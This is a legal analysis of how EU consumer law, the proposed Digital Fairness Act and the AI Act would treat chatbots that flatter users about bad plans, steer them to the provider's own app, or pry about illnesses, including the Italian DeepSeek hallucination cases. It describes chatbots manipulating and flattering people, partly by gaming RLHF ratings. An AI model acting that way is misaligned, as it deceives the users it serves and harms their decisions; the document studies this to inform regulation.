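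A practice is a misleading action if it gives false information, or if it deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer, even if every statement in it is true. The deception must concern a listed topic, such as a product's benefits or price, and be likely to cause a transactional decision that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. A decision can be transactional even if the consumer doesn't pay. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court of Justice counted the decision to enter a shop as transactional, so following a chatbot's link to an app would probably count too.

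Reply B is misleading if it contains a false claim, for example that the provider's app is the only one that can handle value added tax. Under Article 12, authorities can require a trader to prove its factual claims and can treat them as false if the trader doesn't. The case is harder if the chatbot only calls the app "a great choice", because the regulator would have to show that the reply looked like an impartial comparison and that the average consumer took it for one.

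The law may treat the original version of Reply B differently from its control, because the listed topics include "the motives for the commercial practice" and Article 7 also forbids a trader to hide a practice's commercial intent. In the control, somebody ordered the chatbot to recommend the app, so users could be misled about a motive that nobody had in the original. A regulator could still argue that the tilt itself is a material fact that users needed to know, because the rule on misleading omissions doesn't expressly require the trader to know what it leaves out. The company would reply that it can't disclose something it hasn't discovered. It loses that defence, and may also have a motive, once a manager learns of the tilt and keeps it for the sales.

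A 2019 European Union amendment may also help. It requires businesses that let consumers search for products from different traders to disclose the main parameters that determine the ranking. Ranking is defined "irrespective of the technological means used", so a chatbot's ordered list of bookkeeping apps seems to qualify, although the duty exempts online search engines. A provider that doesn't know why its model puts the provider's own app first would struggle to comply.

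Reply A is less likely to be a misleading action, because the praise isn't about a product the user is buying. The regulator would again have to treat the chatbot itself as the product and argue that its provider misled users about its benefits. A public promise would make that easier. The directive prohibits breaking a firm, verifiable commitment in a code of conduct if the trader advertises that the code binds it and the breach is likely to affect a transactional decision. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy when an update made GPT-4o flatter users in April 2025, but a court might well see a company's guidelines for its own model as an aspiration rather than a firm commitment.

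### The average consumer and the vulnerable one

The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". This is a legal standard, not a statistical average, so judges may decide for themselves how a typical consumer would react. Jakubek finds that recent judgments of the Court of Justice have expanded consumer protection. In *Compass Banca* (2024), for example, the Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions.

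That judgment matters for flattery. Only half of the young adults whom Shi and colleagues interviewed recognised excessive flattery, so it seems optimistic to argue, as a company might, that a circumspect person is sceptical of a computer's compliments.

When a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, the court takes an average member of that group as its standard, provided the trader "could reasonably be expected to foresee" the effect on them. The trader need not have wanted the effect or known about it. If the trader could not reasonably have been expected to foresee it, the standard remains the average consumer.

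A chatbot provider can foresee that some of its users will be lonely or ill, even if it doesn't know which ones. After the GPT-4o episode, it would be hard to argue that the effect of flattery on them was unforeseeable. It would be harder to show that the group is clearly identifiable and the only one affected, as the rule requires. Flattery works to some extent on most people. The European Commission's guidance treats vulnerability as "dynamic and situational", according to the law firm Wiggin (2022), and this description fits a person who becomes easier to influence after a bereavement. But that person's group is no easier to identify unless, for example, the bereavement is stored in the chatbot's memory.

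### Pressure from a chatbot

A practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence, and is likely to change a transactional decision. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. Compliments don't normally apply pressure, and a consumer can easily decline to answer a single question about illnesses, like the one in Reply C. A shop's chatbot that asked the question again in every conversation and used the answers to sell vitamins would more likely be aggressive, because courts must consider how persistent a practice is.

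They also have to consider whether the trader exploited a serious misfortune "of which the trader is aware". It's unclear what that means when a user tells only the chatbot about a cancer diagnosis. No employee has read the message, but the company's servers store it and its model uses it to write the next reply. The company would say nobody there knew. A regulator could answer that the company should not be able to use information to sell things and then deny knowing it. Awareness is only one factor, so a company that wins this argument may still have acted aggressively, for example because its chatbot made cancelling a subscription exhausting.

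Esposito and Ferreira argue in *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* that interfaces that keep people online by exploiting data and behavioural traits are unlawful under these rules, either as undue influence or under the general clause. The same argument could readily apply to a chatbot that flatters people into longer conversations. However, spending more time in a conversation is not by itself a purchase, so the regulator would also need to interpret "transactional decision" broadly.

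### Professional diligence, and whether distortion needs a purpose

The general clause prohibits a practice that is contrary to professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour with regard to the product. Professional diligence is the special skill and care that people may reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith. It is an objective standard, much like the reasonable care that Ayres and Balkin would require of AI companies. A developer can therefore defend itself under the general clause by showing that it took care, but that defence would not be available if the reply were misleading.

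Jakubek notes that interpretations of the standard of care diverge. After the GPT-4o update, a company that launched a consumer chatbot without testing it for sycophancy would have trouble showing that it had been diligent. Because the standard refers to good faith, a court could expect such testing even if the company's competitors don't do it.

The most serious textual argument for an intent test comes from the definition of material distortion, which is "using a commercial practice to appreciably impair" people's capacity for informed choice, causing them to decide differently about a product. In ordinary English, people who use something to achieve a result usually want that result. A company could say that it used RLHF to make its model helpful and never used anything to impair anyone's judgment. It could add that *UPC Magyarorszag* doesn't decide the matter, because the Court was interpreting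 the rule on misleading actions, which doesn't contain this phrase.

The company is right about the limits of the judgment, but its reading fits badly with the rest of the directive. The general clause concerns effects, since it covers practices that are merely "likely" to distort behaviour. The rule on vulnerable consumers depends on what the trader could have foreseen, which would be largely irrelevant if the trader had to intend the distortion anyway. Article 11(2) allows orders against all unfair practices without proof of intention, including those that break only the general clause. Other language versions have equal force, and the French one avoids the ambiguity by referring simply to using a practice that appreciably impairs the consumer's ability, although the German one resembles the English. A court would probably conclude that the definition describes an effect.

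The European Commission's guidance of December 2021 covers dark patterns, according to the Commission's *Unfair commercial practices directive* page. Under this guidance too, a dark pattern can be deployed without intention, according to Wiggin's summary. But the guidance also calls dark patterns a type of "malicious nudging", in a passage quoted in Taylor Wessing's *What is a dark pattern* (2022), and "malicious" usually implies intent. Either way, the guidance is not binding.

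Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, takes the opposite view in *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025). It argues that calling something a dark pattern requires a certain level of intent, because words such as "manipulation" and "tricking" imply a conscious decision by the trader. The label may require intent, but according to the guidance, which the firm itself quotes, the UCPD applies to unfair practices "regardless of their classification". An authority can therefore act against Reply B as a misleading recommendation without calling it a dark pattern.

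### The Italian cases on false answers

In April 2025, Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek under the Italian version of these rules. The AGCM alleged that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about hallucinations, meaning answers that contain inaccurate, misleading or invented information. The chat window showed only the words "AI-generated, for reference only", in English even when the conversation was in Italian. The terms of use gave more detail, but they were also in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage to find the link.

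*Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a decision by the communications regulator AGCOM, sets out the AGCM's legal theory. On this theory, choosing DeepSeek over a competitor's chatbot is a transactional decision, and people who don't know about hallucinations make it wrongly believing that they can fully rely on the answers. The lack of a warning about hallucinations can also affect their later decisions about matters such as health or money. The theory avoids the difficulty with Reply A because the product is the chatbot and the missing information concerns its reliability, so the AGCM doesn't have to connect any particular reply with a sale. The AGCM pursued the case even though DeepSeek's service was free and the company ran no advertising campaigns in Italy.

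DeepSeek answered that no AI company can eliminate hallucinations and that its existing notices were sufficient. It still offered commitments, which the AGCM (2025) accepted on 16 December 2025, closing the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek promised permanent warnings in Italian below the chat box and on the registration page, and others in answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also promised to translate its terms and to reduce hallucinations through better training data, reinforcement learning and access to current sources. If DeepSeek breaks these commitments, the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million.

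The two Italian authorities disagreed about which law applied. AGCOM, which oversees the DSA in Italy, refused to give the opinion the AGCM had requested. It considered DeepSeek a kind of search engine and the case a matter for the DSA. The AGCM replied that users had to switch the search function on, and that many conversations involved no searching. To show this, it asked Google and DeepSeek how they were. Google returned results for a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek said it was well and asked the same question back. The AGCM also insisted that consumer law applies alongside sector-specific rules unless the two impose incompatible obligations.

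The AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) reports that two later cases also ended in commitments, one involving the French developer Mistral and the other the Turkish company behind NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. NOVA AI agreed to tell consumers that it is only a single interface to these chatbots and does not combine or process their answers. The AGCM has therefore used these rules against a company that passes on other chatbots' replies as well as against developers. In DeepSeek's case, it also treated the subsidiary that supplied the underlying technology as a trader in its own right. Because all three cases ended in commitments, no court has tested that approach in them.

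It is unclear how much a warning protects the company that displays it. The Court of Justice considered it irrelevant that Szabó could have checked UPC's answer elsewhere, so a notice telling users to verify everything might not excuse a specific false statement about the shop's own treadmill. But the notice could change what the average consumer expects from the chatbot.

A notice about inaccuracies would also not have told the user in Reply A the important fact that the chatbot praises plans regardless of their quality. Under the AGCM's theory, a provider that knows of this tendency might have to disclose it. Disclosure would help some users, but others might still prefer the flattering reply. Some of the people Shi and colleagues interviewed preferred such replies even though they recognised the flattery.

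## The proposed Digital Fairness Act: a ban that covers every trader

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would give consumer law its own general ban on dark patterns. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), or DFA, would repeal the UCPD, carry over its rules on misleading, aggressive and otherwise unfair practices, and add a chapter called "Digital fairness". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can still change any part of the proposal or reject it, and the UCPD stays in force in the meantime.

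The switch from a directive to a regulation is meant to let the Commission investigate large cross-border infringements itself, because it can enforce only rules that apply directly (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for such infringements. The provider of a standalone chatbot outside the DSA's ban could then face the same regulator and maximum fine under consumer law as under the DSA.

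### Article 10 beside Article 25 of the DSA

Article 10(1) would forbid traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The wording closely follows Article 25 of the DSA, but the differences matter for chatbots.

| | DSA, Article 25 (in force) | DFA, Article 10 (proposed) |
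|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Online platforms, except most small ones | Every trader with an online interface |
| Whom it protects | Consumers and business users | Consumers |
| Deception and manipulation | The interface deceives or manipulates | The interface is likely to deceive or manipulate |
| Other distortion | Of free and informed decisions | Of economic behaviour |
| Practices covered by the UCPD or GDPR | Excluded | Not excluded |

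Because the proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would cover every trader, it would subject a retailer's own chatbot to a ban written specifically against dark patterns for the first time. Article 16e of the Consumer Rights Directive already imposes such a ban on banks when they sell financial services at a distance. The DFA's general rule would absorb that article, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Dolejš's Czech summary of law firms' briefings, adds that a trader's size would matter only when an authority sets the penalty.

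The proposal would also narrow the scope of Article 25 of the DSA. Because references to the UCPD in other EU laws would become references to the DFA, the DSA's exclusion for practices covered by the UCPD would extend to interfaces that the new Article 10 forbids, even on the narrow reading of "covered". If a social network's chatbot misled consumers, consumer law would apply instead of Article 25. Article 25 would still protect business users, and perhaps non-economic decisions, such as the choice of a news feed. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, asks legislators to clarify how the overlapping bans and their enforcers relate to each other.

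### What "likely to" settles

Because of the words "likely to", a regulator does not have to prove that an interface actually deceived anybody. The same words make it hard to read an intent test into "manipulate". Grammatically, the manner in which the interface runs must be likely to manipulate consumers, and a manner has no intentions. An intent test would also require the regulator to prove that an intention was likely, which makes little sense.

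As proposed, Article 10 is best read as an effect test. Whether the company had broken it would not depend on whether somebody had ordered the chatbot to praise every plan, as in the control version of Reply A. One textual argument for an intent test would remain if the UCPD's definition of material distortion carries over with the rest of the directive's substance, because the word "using" in that definition sounds purposeful. But the argument is no stronger than it is today, and it affects only the last part of Article 10(1).

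The phrase creates a different problem when a chatbot's replies vary. Suppose a shop's chatbot misleads one customer in a thousand. Any particular customer is unlikely to be misled, but about a thousand in a million will be. Article 10 refers to "consumers" in the plural, so a regulator could argue that the total number of victims is what matters. The company would answer that, by that standard, every large service is "likely" to deceive somebody.

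A court could avoid both extremes by looking only at conversations in which the problem can arise. For Reply A, it would ask how often the chatbot praises a plan when the plan is bad, leaving out unrelated conversations about recipes or homework. This approach also fits the word "manner", which describes how an interface generally operates. A single false answer could still break the rule on misleading practices, which the DFA would keep.

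### Interface, service or behaviour

Article 10 uses the term "online interface", as the DSA does, so the dispute over whether a generated sentence is part of the interface or merely appears in it would continue unless the final text settles it. The EU's 2017 regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities defines the term slightly differently, as software that a trader operates and that gives consumers access to its goods or services. Neither definition mentions generated text.

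The 2017 wording would suit a shop's chatbot, because customers reach the goods by talking to it. It would suit a general chatbot less well, because the replies are the service itself. The provider could argue that the text box is the interface and that Reply A, which the user reaches through it, is part of the service.

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, whose wording fits chatbots better than Article 10's. It would require providers of AI companions accessible to minors to avoid features and "system behaviors" that simulate relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The same duty would apply to general conversational chatbots. A company could argue that the Commission knew how to regulate a model's behaviour and chose to regulate only interfaces in Article 10. A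 regulator could answer that the KIDS Act is stricter because it protects children, and that Article 10 borrowed its wording from the DSA for consistency. Legislators could settle the question by adding "system behaviors" to Article 10.

Before the proposal appeared, academics had suggested another solution in the DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026), which recommended widening the definition of commercial practices to cover all the influences, designs and interactions that people encounter online. A conversation is plainly an interaction, so under that definition a regulator would not need to classify it as an interface.

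Uncertainty about whether a chatbot's reply is part of an interface would matter less under the proposed Act than under the DSA. If a court decided that a reply was not part of an interface, the regulator could still rely on the rules carried over from the UCPD and would lose mainly the advantages of the new chapter.

### Flattery and the decision to keep talking

One of those advantages is that Article 5(4)(c) would make any breach of the digital fairness chapter unfair in itself, probably without proof of carelessness. As with misleading practices under the UCPD, diligence would probably be no defence, so a developer that had tested carefully for sycophancy could still break Article 10 if its chatbot remained likely to manipulate people. Such testing is a defence under the UCPD's general clause.

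A practice would still need a link to a product, because the Commission's explanatory memorandum limits the new rules to commercial practices towards consumers. Article 3(3) would make that link easier to find for Reply A, the praise for a bad business plan, by confirming that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as a clarification of how the UCPD has come to be interpreted.

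A regulator could then argue that flattery keeps people using even a free chatbot. An internal A/B test in which a more flattering version retained more users would be good evidence. Useful answers also bring people back, so the regulator would have to show that the praise distorted users' decision to return and did not simply please them. The €8,000 would remain out of reach, as it is under the UCPD, and the user might still not count as a consumer.

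The proposal would also change the test for vulnerable consumers. Article 5(3) would refer to disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", instead of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Sibony and colleagues approve of the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. A recently bereaved user would fit the new wording more easily than the present one. Ordinary loneliness might not be grave enough, although Domínguez de Olazábal lists loneliness, exhaustion and money worries among the things that change how people respond to commercial pressure. Christel Schaldemose, a Social Democrat in the European Parliament, doubts the distinction between vulnerable and other consumers, saying that most people can be deceived online.

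### The recommendation and the health question

Reply B, the recommendation of the provider's own bookkeeping app, is easier to bring under Article 10 because the provider sells the product. The regulator could run the same request many times and show that the chatbot usually puts the provider's app above better ones while appearing to compare them impartially. It would not have to find a false sentence or a hidden motive. Article 10 would protect someone who wants the app for household spending, but not a freelancer who wants it for work. The freelancer might still be able to use Article 25 of the DSA if the chatbot is on a social network, but neither ban would help if it is a standalone service.

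Reply C fits the DSA's wording better than the DFA's. A user's decision to tell a chatbot about an illness may not be free and informed, but it is not obviously economic behaviour. A regulator would have to rely on the words "deceive or manipulate". That could work if the chatbot implied that it needed the information to write the cover letter. The case would be weak if the chatbot only asked a plain question that the user could ignore.

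Article 12 would limit what a company could do with the answer by banning advertising targeted through profiling that uses special categories of data, which include health data. If a user disclosed an illness, the provider could not use it in such profiling to choose which advertisements the user sees. This would remove one commercial benefit of prying, though the provider could still ask the question. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment also included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves it out.

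### The ten blacklisted patterns in conversation

The proposed blacklist contains 62 practices that would be unfair in all circumstances, ten of them dark patterns. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported on a draft of the ten two days before the proposal was published. The Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 gives a fuller list from that draft in *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), and every practice on that list could occur in a conversation.

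| Practice in the leaked draft | A chatbot's version |
|---|---|
| Making it much harder to cancel than to sign up | It asks ten questions before accepting a cancellation |
| Hiding prices or renewal terms | It offers a free trial without mentioning the automatic renewal |
| Falsely suggesting that there is no other option | It says the customer needs the premium plan when the basic one would do |
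| False or unqualified claims about stock or popularity | It says only five are left without checking |
| Stressing scarcity repeatedly at checkout | It repeats the warning in every message until the customer pays |
| Pre-selecting extras or larger quantities | It adds a warranty to the basket unless the customer objects |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | It says that sensible parents buy the insurance |
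| Repeatedly asking people to change a decision | It keeps returning to an offer the customer has declined |
| Confusing double negatives | It asks whether the customer would rather not stop receiving offers |
| Faking a notice that someone has contacted the user | It announces a message from a person who does not exist |

A false claim about stock is the clearest case of a dark pattern with no designer. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, used a false "only five left" as an example when presenting the proposal. A model that has learned from millions of shopping pages could produce that sentence just because such pages often contain it. Under the blacklist, an authority would not have to prove that the claim had harmed anyone. But the final wording of each entry will matter,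 because a ban on "faking" a notice leaves more room to argue about intent than a ban on giving false information.

None of the three replies, as written, is on the list. Reply B would come close if the chatbot falsely claimed that no other app could do the job, and Reply C would come close if the chatbot asked about illnesses again after the user had refused to discuss them. Reply A doesn't resemble any of the ten items.

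Article 10(3) would allow the Commission to add new patterns through delegated acts, which change non-essential parts of a law without passing a new one. The Commission could in principle add flattery, but a blacklist works best for practices an inspector can recognise on sight, and praise is a problem only when the user's idea doesn't deserve it. An entry would probably have to describe a measurable tendency, such as praising weak and strong plans equally often. A company could also challenge the entry in court as a political choice that belongs to the legislature, since the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts disputes over what counts as an essential element. Sibony and colleagues support the power and would extend it to the whole blacklist, because unfair practices also develop offline.

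### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 deals with features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily visits, and what Domínguez de Olazábal describes as "certain AI interactions". Reports on the leaked draft describe these interactions as AI systems that simulate human relationships to keep people interacting. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

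For adults, companies would mainly have to provide an off switch. Autoplay is simple to switch off, but sycophancy is a tendency across a model's replies, so a provider would have to offer something like a blunter mode, perhaps by changing the system prompt. OpenAI reduced much of GPT-4o's flattery that way before it withdrew the update. Users would also have to know about the flattery before they looked for the switch. And Article 17 might not apply to Reply A, because a chatbot can praise a business plan without pretending to be the user's friend.

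The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default. It rejected the idea in its impact assessment, partly to avoid disrupting business models and users' experience, even though 58 per cent of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. Virkkunen argues that many adults enjoy features such as streaks in exercise or language apps, and promises that the switch must be very visible. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the proposal for the Greens in Parliament, expects the switch to become another "stupid cookie banner" and points out that technology companies had asked for an opt-out.

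Companies could also use the switch as a defence, arguing that Article 17 is the specific rule for AI relationships and that a companion chatbot that can be switched off therefore complies with the law, however manipulative it is. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to exclude that argument. The better reading is that the two articles impose separate duties, since switching off simulated affection would not correct a deceptive recommendation. Article 29 would ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the digital chapter, "including interface design", so a chatbot that talked users out of using the switch could breach it even if a court did not regard the chatbot's words as part of an interface.

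### Chatbots that conclude contracts

Articles 26 and 27 cover automated systems, meaning software that can, without human intervention, make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as purchases. A chatbot that only recommends a bookkeeping app doesn't meet this definition, but one that can also subscribe the user to it does, even if the user has to approve every purchase.

On first use, the consumer would choose to confirm every contract, none, or only those that meet certain criteria, such as being above a set price. Whatever the consumer chose, if the system's provider is paid for proposing a contract or there is a conflict of interest involving the merchant, Article 26(4)(b) would require the system to disclose this and then wait for the consumer's confirmation. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, calls this a duty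 of loyalty written as a product specification.

This is probably the proposal's best rule for Reply B, because it depends on a relationship that investigators can establish from company records. If the chatbot proposes its own provider's app, the provider has an obvious interest in the sale. It would not matter whether the preference came from an instruction in the system prompt or from the training data, or whether anyone had noticed it. The recitals reportedly give a merchant's preference for certain products as an example, which supports applying the rule to a company's own goods. An express statement would help, because a conflict of interest "with the merchant" is an odd phrase when the provider is the merchant.

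The rule would not correct every bias. It would not require disclosure if an agent always chose a famous brand because that brand dominated its training data, and the agent's provider had no dealings with the brand. Article 26 also does not cover financial services, and Article 27 reduces the information duties when software acts for both the buyer and the seller.

### Objections and the timetable

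EDRi, the digital rights network that Domínguez de Olazábal advises, had asked for more in a position paper (EDRi, 2026). It called for a duty of fairness covering both interfaces and "optimisation systems", a term that could easily include training on users' ratings. It also wanted traders to prove that their services were fair. That would make a large difference for chatbots, because the developer holds the training records and test results that a regulator lacks.

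*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued in the public consultation that no new law was needed because existing EU law already addresses the harms. In January 2026, Freshfields warned in *The EU’s proposed Digital Fairness Act* that another law could make the rules more complex for platforms already subject to the DSA. In October 2026, Germany's government objected that the Commission had not sufficiently shown the need to turn the UCPD into a regulation, and said it would rather amend the existing directives.

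The companies are partly right about chatbots. The UCPD already prohibits a false claim about a bookkeeping app without proof of intent, and the DFA would change little there except who enforces the ban. Their argument is weaker for flattery, where a regulator now has to interpret "transactional decision" broadly and will often have to prove a lack of diligence. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), a statement from the European consumer organisation, supports the proposal because the DSA and the AI Act are limited in scope and the UCPD, the safety net beneath them, needs reworking. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that current law often prohibits deceptive design, but observes that it has spread anyway.

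The impact assessment estimates that the proposed measures would bring consumers €13.7 billion a year in benefits, including the value of their time, and businesses €678 million a year in continuing costs. Both estimates cover the measures as a whole, so they are little help in judging whether a chatbot's compliments are worth regulating.

Parliament and the Council had not adopted positions when the proposal appeared, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final regulation entered into force. The DSA took just under two years from proposal to adoption. At the same pace, Article 10 would start to apply in late 2029.

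## EU rules beside consumer law: the AI Act and data protection

While the Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal, two EU regulations already apply to chatbots that are not part of a platform and to replies that sell nothing. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people into seriously harmful decisions, and the GDPR limits what companies may do with personal data. A regulator could use the AI Act against Reply A, the praise for a bad business plan, if the loss was serious enough. It could use the GDPR against Reply C, the question about illnesses asked during work on a cover letter. It usually could not use either regulation against Reply B, the recommendation of the provider's own bookkeeping app.

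### The four conditions of the AI Act's ban

A regulator has to prove four things, according to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025:

1. A company placed an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it. Providers and deployers can both break the ban.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, which work outside conscious awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
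3. The technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The regulator must also show a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. The ban does not require a sale, a platform or an interface. It protects everybody, so the user in Reply A does not have to be a consumer.

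Written replies are rarely subliminal, since the user can read every word. But *Recital 29* of the act also treats techniques as manipulative if people are aware of them but "are not able to control or resist" them. Some of Shi and colleagues' interviewees preferred replies they had recognised as flattery, which is not the same as being unable to resist them.

Under the guidelines, a likely effect on the average person in the affected group is enough to meet the third condition, a test drawn from the UCPD. Where a system tailors its influence to each user, an authority may instead look at the effect on a specific person. This could help with a chatbot that flatters one user and criticises another.

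### "Purposefully" and "effect"

The second condition contains the word "purposefully", but an effect alone satisfies the third. A company defending Reply A could reconcile the two by arguing that somebody must choose the manipulative technique on purpose but need not intend the user's resulting decision. On that reading, the control version could break the ban even if nobody wanted the user to invest, because somebody ordered the chatbot to praise every business idea. Nobody chose the flattery in the original version, so it would not break the ban.

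This reading is reasonable, since it makes neither word redundant. The guidelines lend it some support by telling authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the act's highest fines.

Recital 29 leaves open whether a company must intend to manipulate. It says that the company need not have "the intention to cause significant harm", but also that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour where the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. A company could argue from this that intention matters. A regulator could answer that the recital allows an authority to assume the intention when the cause lies inside the system, as with a habit learned in training.

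The European Commission rejects the company's reading. Its guidelines define purposefully manipulative techniques as those that "are designed or objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. The ban therefore also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". According to the guidelines, this can happen when the training data contain many examples of manipulation, or when manipulative replies "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback by earning good ratings. The second case is close to the likely origin of Reply A.

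The drafting history supports the same reading. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques deployed "in order to" distort behaviour, and legislators replaced that phrase with "the objective, or the effect". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban applies even without intent to manipulate. That seems the better view, but the guidelines do not bind courts, and a judge who starts from the ordinary meaning of "purposefully" could disagree.

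A regulator may be able to avoid the argument by alleging deception. The guidelines treat deceptive techniques as a separate category to which "purposefully" does not apply, although the article's grammar would allow the word to cover both manipulative and deceptive techniques. They define deception as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people. That definition could fit Reply A if the chatbot said that the business would make a profit even though each product costs more to make than customers will pay.

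### The defence for careful developers

The guidelines make an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental". A system that shows such behaviour does not count as purposefully manipulative if its provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Hallucinations may likewise fall outside the ban if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither intended for nor deployed in sensitive contexts such as health or education.

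As the Commission reads it, the ban comes close to a standard of reasonable care. It can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, but a developer that took sensible precautions has a defence. The UCPD's rule on misleading practices is stricter, because a company can breach it despite taking care.

The guidelines don't explain when manipulation is incidental. A single strange reply after an unusual series of messages probably is. If a model praises most weak business plans because its training rewarded praise, the manipulation is hard to call incidental. The guidelines' example of reinforcement learning would make little sense if the exception covered such cases.

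Their clearest example of unintended manipulation is a well-being chatbot whose provider wants it to encourage healthy habits. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and took no appropriate measures, even though the provider intended neither the advice nor the harm.

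The European Commission expects the provider of a general chatbot to act before release, for instance through safe design, technical safeguards, limits on use and clear information. Deployers should not bypass those safeguards. A business would be doing roughly that if it added "Praise every business idea" to the system prompt of a model whose provider had trained it to give honest criticism.

The act does not apply to research and testing before release, so a developer can measure how easily its model flatters people without breaking the ban. This reduces the advantage that a law can otherwise give to companies that never test. But the exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so an A/B test on ordinary users, like the one OpenAI ran before releasing its GPT-4o update, would probably have to comply with the ban.

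### Why most flattery falls below the harm threshold

Most compliments from a chatbot, such as telling someone that their mediocre poem is wonderful, lead to no decision, so the AI Act does not prohibit them. Even when flattery changes a decision, the prohibition applies only if the resulting harm is significant.

The act doesn't define significant harm or set a minimum loss. The guidelines describe such harm as a significant adverse impact on someone's physical or psychological health or financial interests. An authority should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

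| | Manipulative or deceptive technique | Changed decision | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | Likely if the model regularly praises weak plans | Yes, if the user would not otherwise have invested | Possible: the user lost €8,000 |
| Reply B | Possible if a biased recommendation looks like an impartial comparison | Yes, if the user would have picked a better app | Very unlikely: the user has a worse app or pays somewhat more |
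| Reply C | Doubtful for a plain question; stronger if the chatbot implies that it needs the answer | Yes, if the user would otherwise have kept the illness private | Unlikely, unless the information reaches someone who uses it against the user |

The ban could cover Reply A only because legislators widened it. The 2021 proposal covered only physical and psychological harm, so a purely financial loss would not have counted. Whether a loss of €8,000 is significant now depends largely on the person who loses it. It could be disastrous for someone with €10,000 in savings but minor for a wealthy investor.

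The provider would probably also dispute causation. It might argue that the user had already decided to invest, or that a relative had been just as encouraging. The guidelines exclude harm from outside factors that a company could not reasonably foresee or control. But they would not excuse a provider that failed to consider that people might act on its chatbot's advice, which few developers could call unforeseeable after the GPT-4o update.

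The guidelines make it difficult to add small losses together. Suppose Reply B leads a million people to each spend €20 more than they need to, for a total of €20 million. The guidelines take the number of victims into account, but they also say that the effects on individuals should be "material and significant in each case", which €20 is not. Consumer law suits this kind of loss much better because the UCPD has no such threshold.

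Adding an instruction such as "Always recommend our own app" to the system prompt would not change the result for Reply B. The instruction may make the technique purposeful, but the reply would do no more harm to each user than the original version does. The same is true of the control version of Reply C. For everyday chatbot replies, the harm threshold is therefore a bigger obstacle than the word "purposefully".

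Flattery becomes more dangerous when it continues for weeks, and Recital 29 expressly includes harm that accumulates over time. The guidelines describe an AI companion that makes people emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. Under the guidelines, the ban doesn't cover a companion whose human manner makes it more engaging but is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency, even if its provider designed that manner deliberately.

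The ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm. Loneliness is not listed, but according to the guidelines, exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a).

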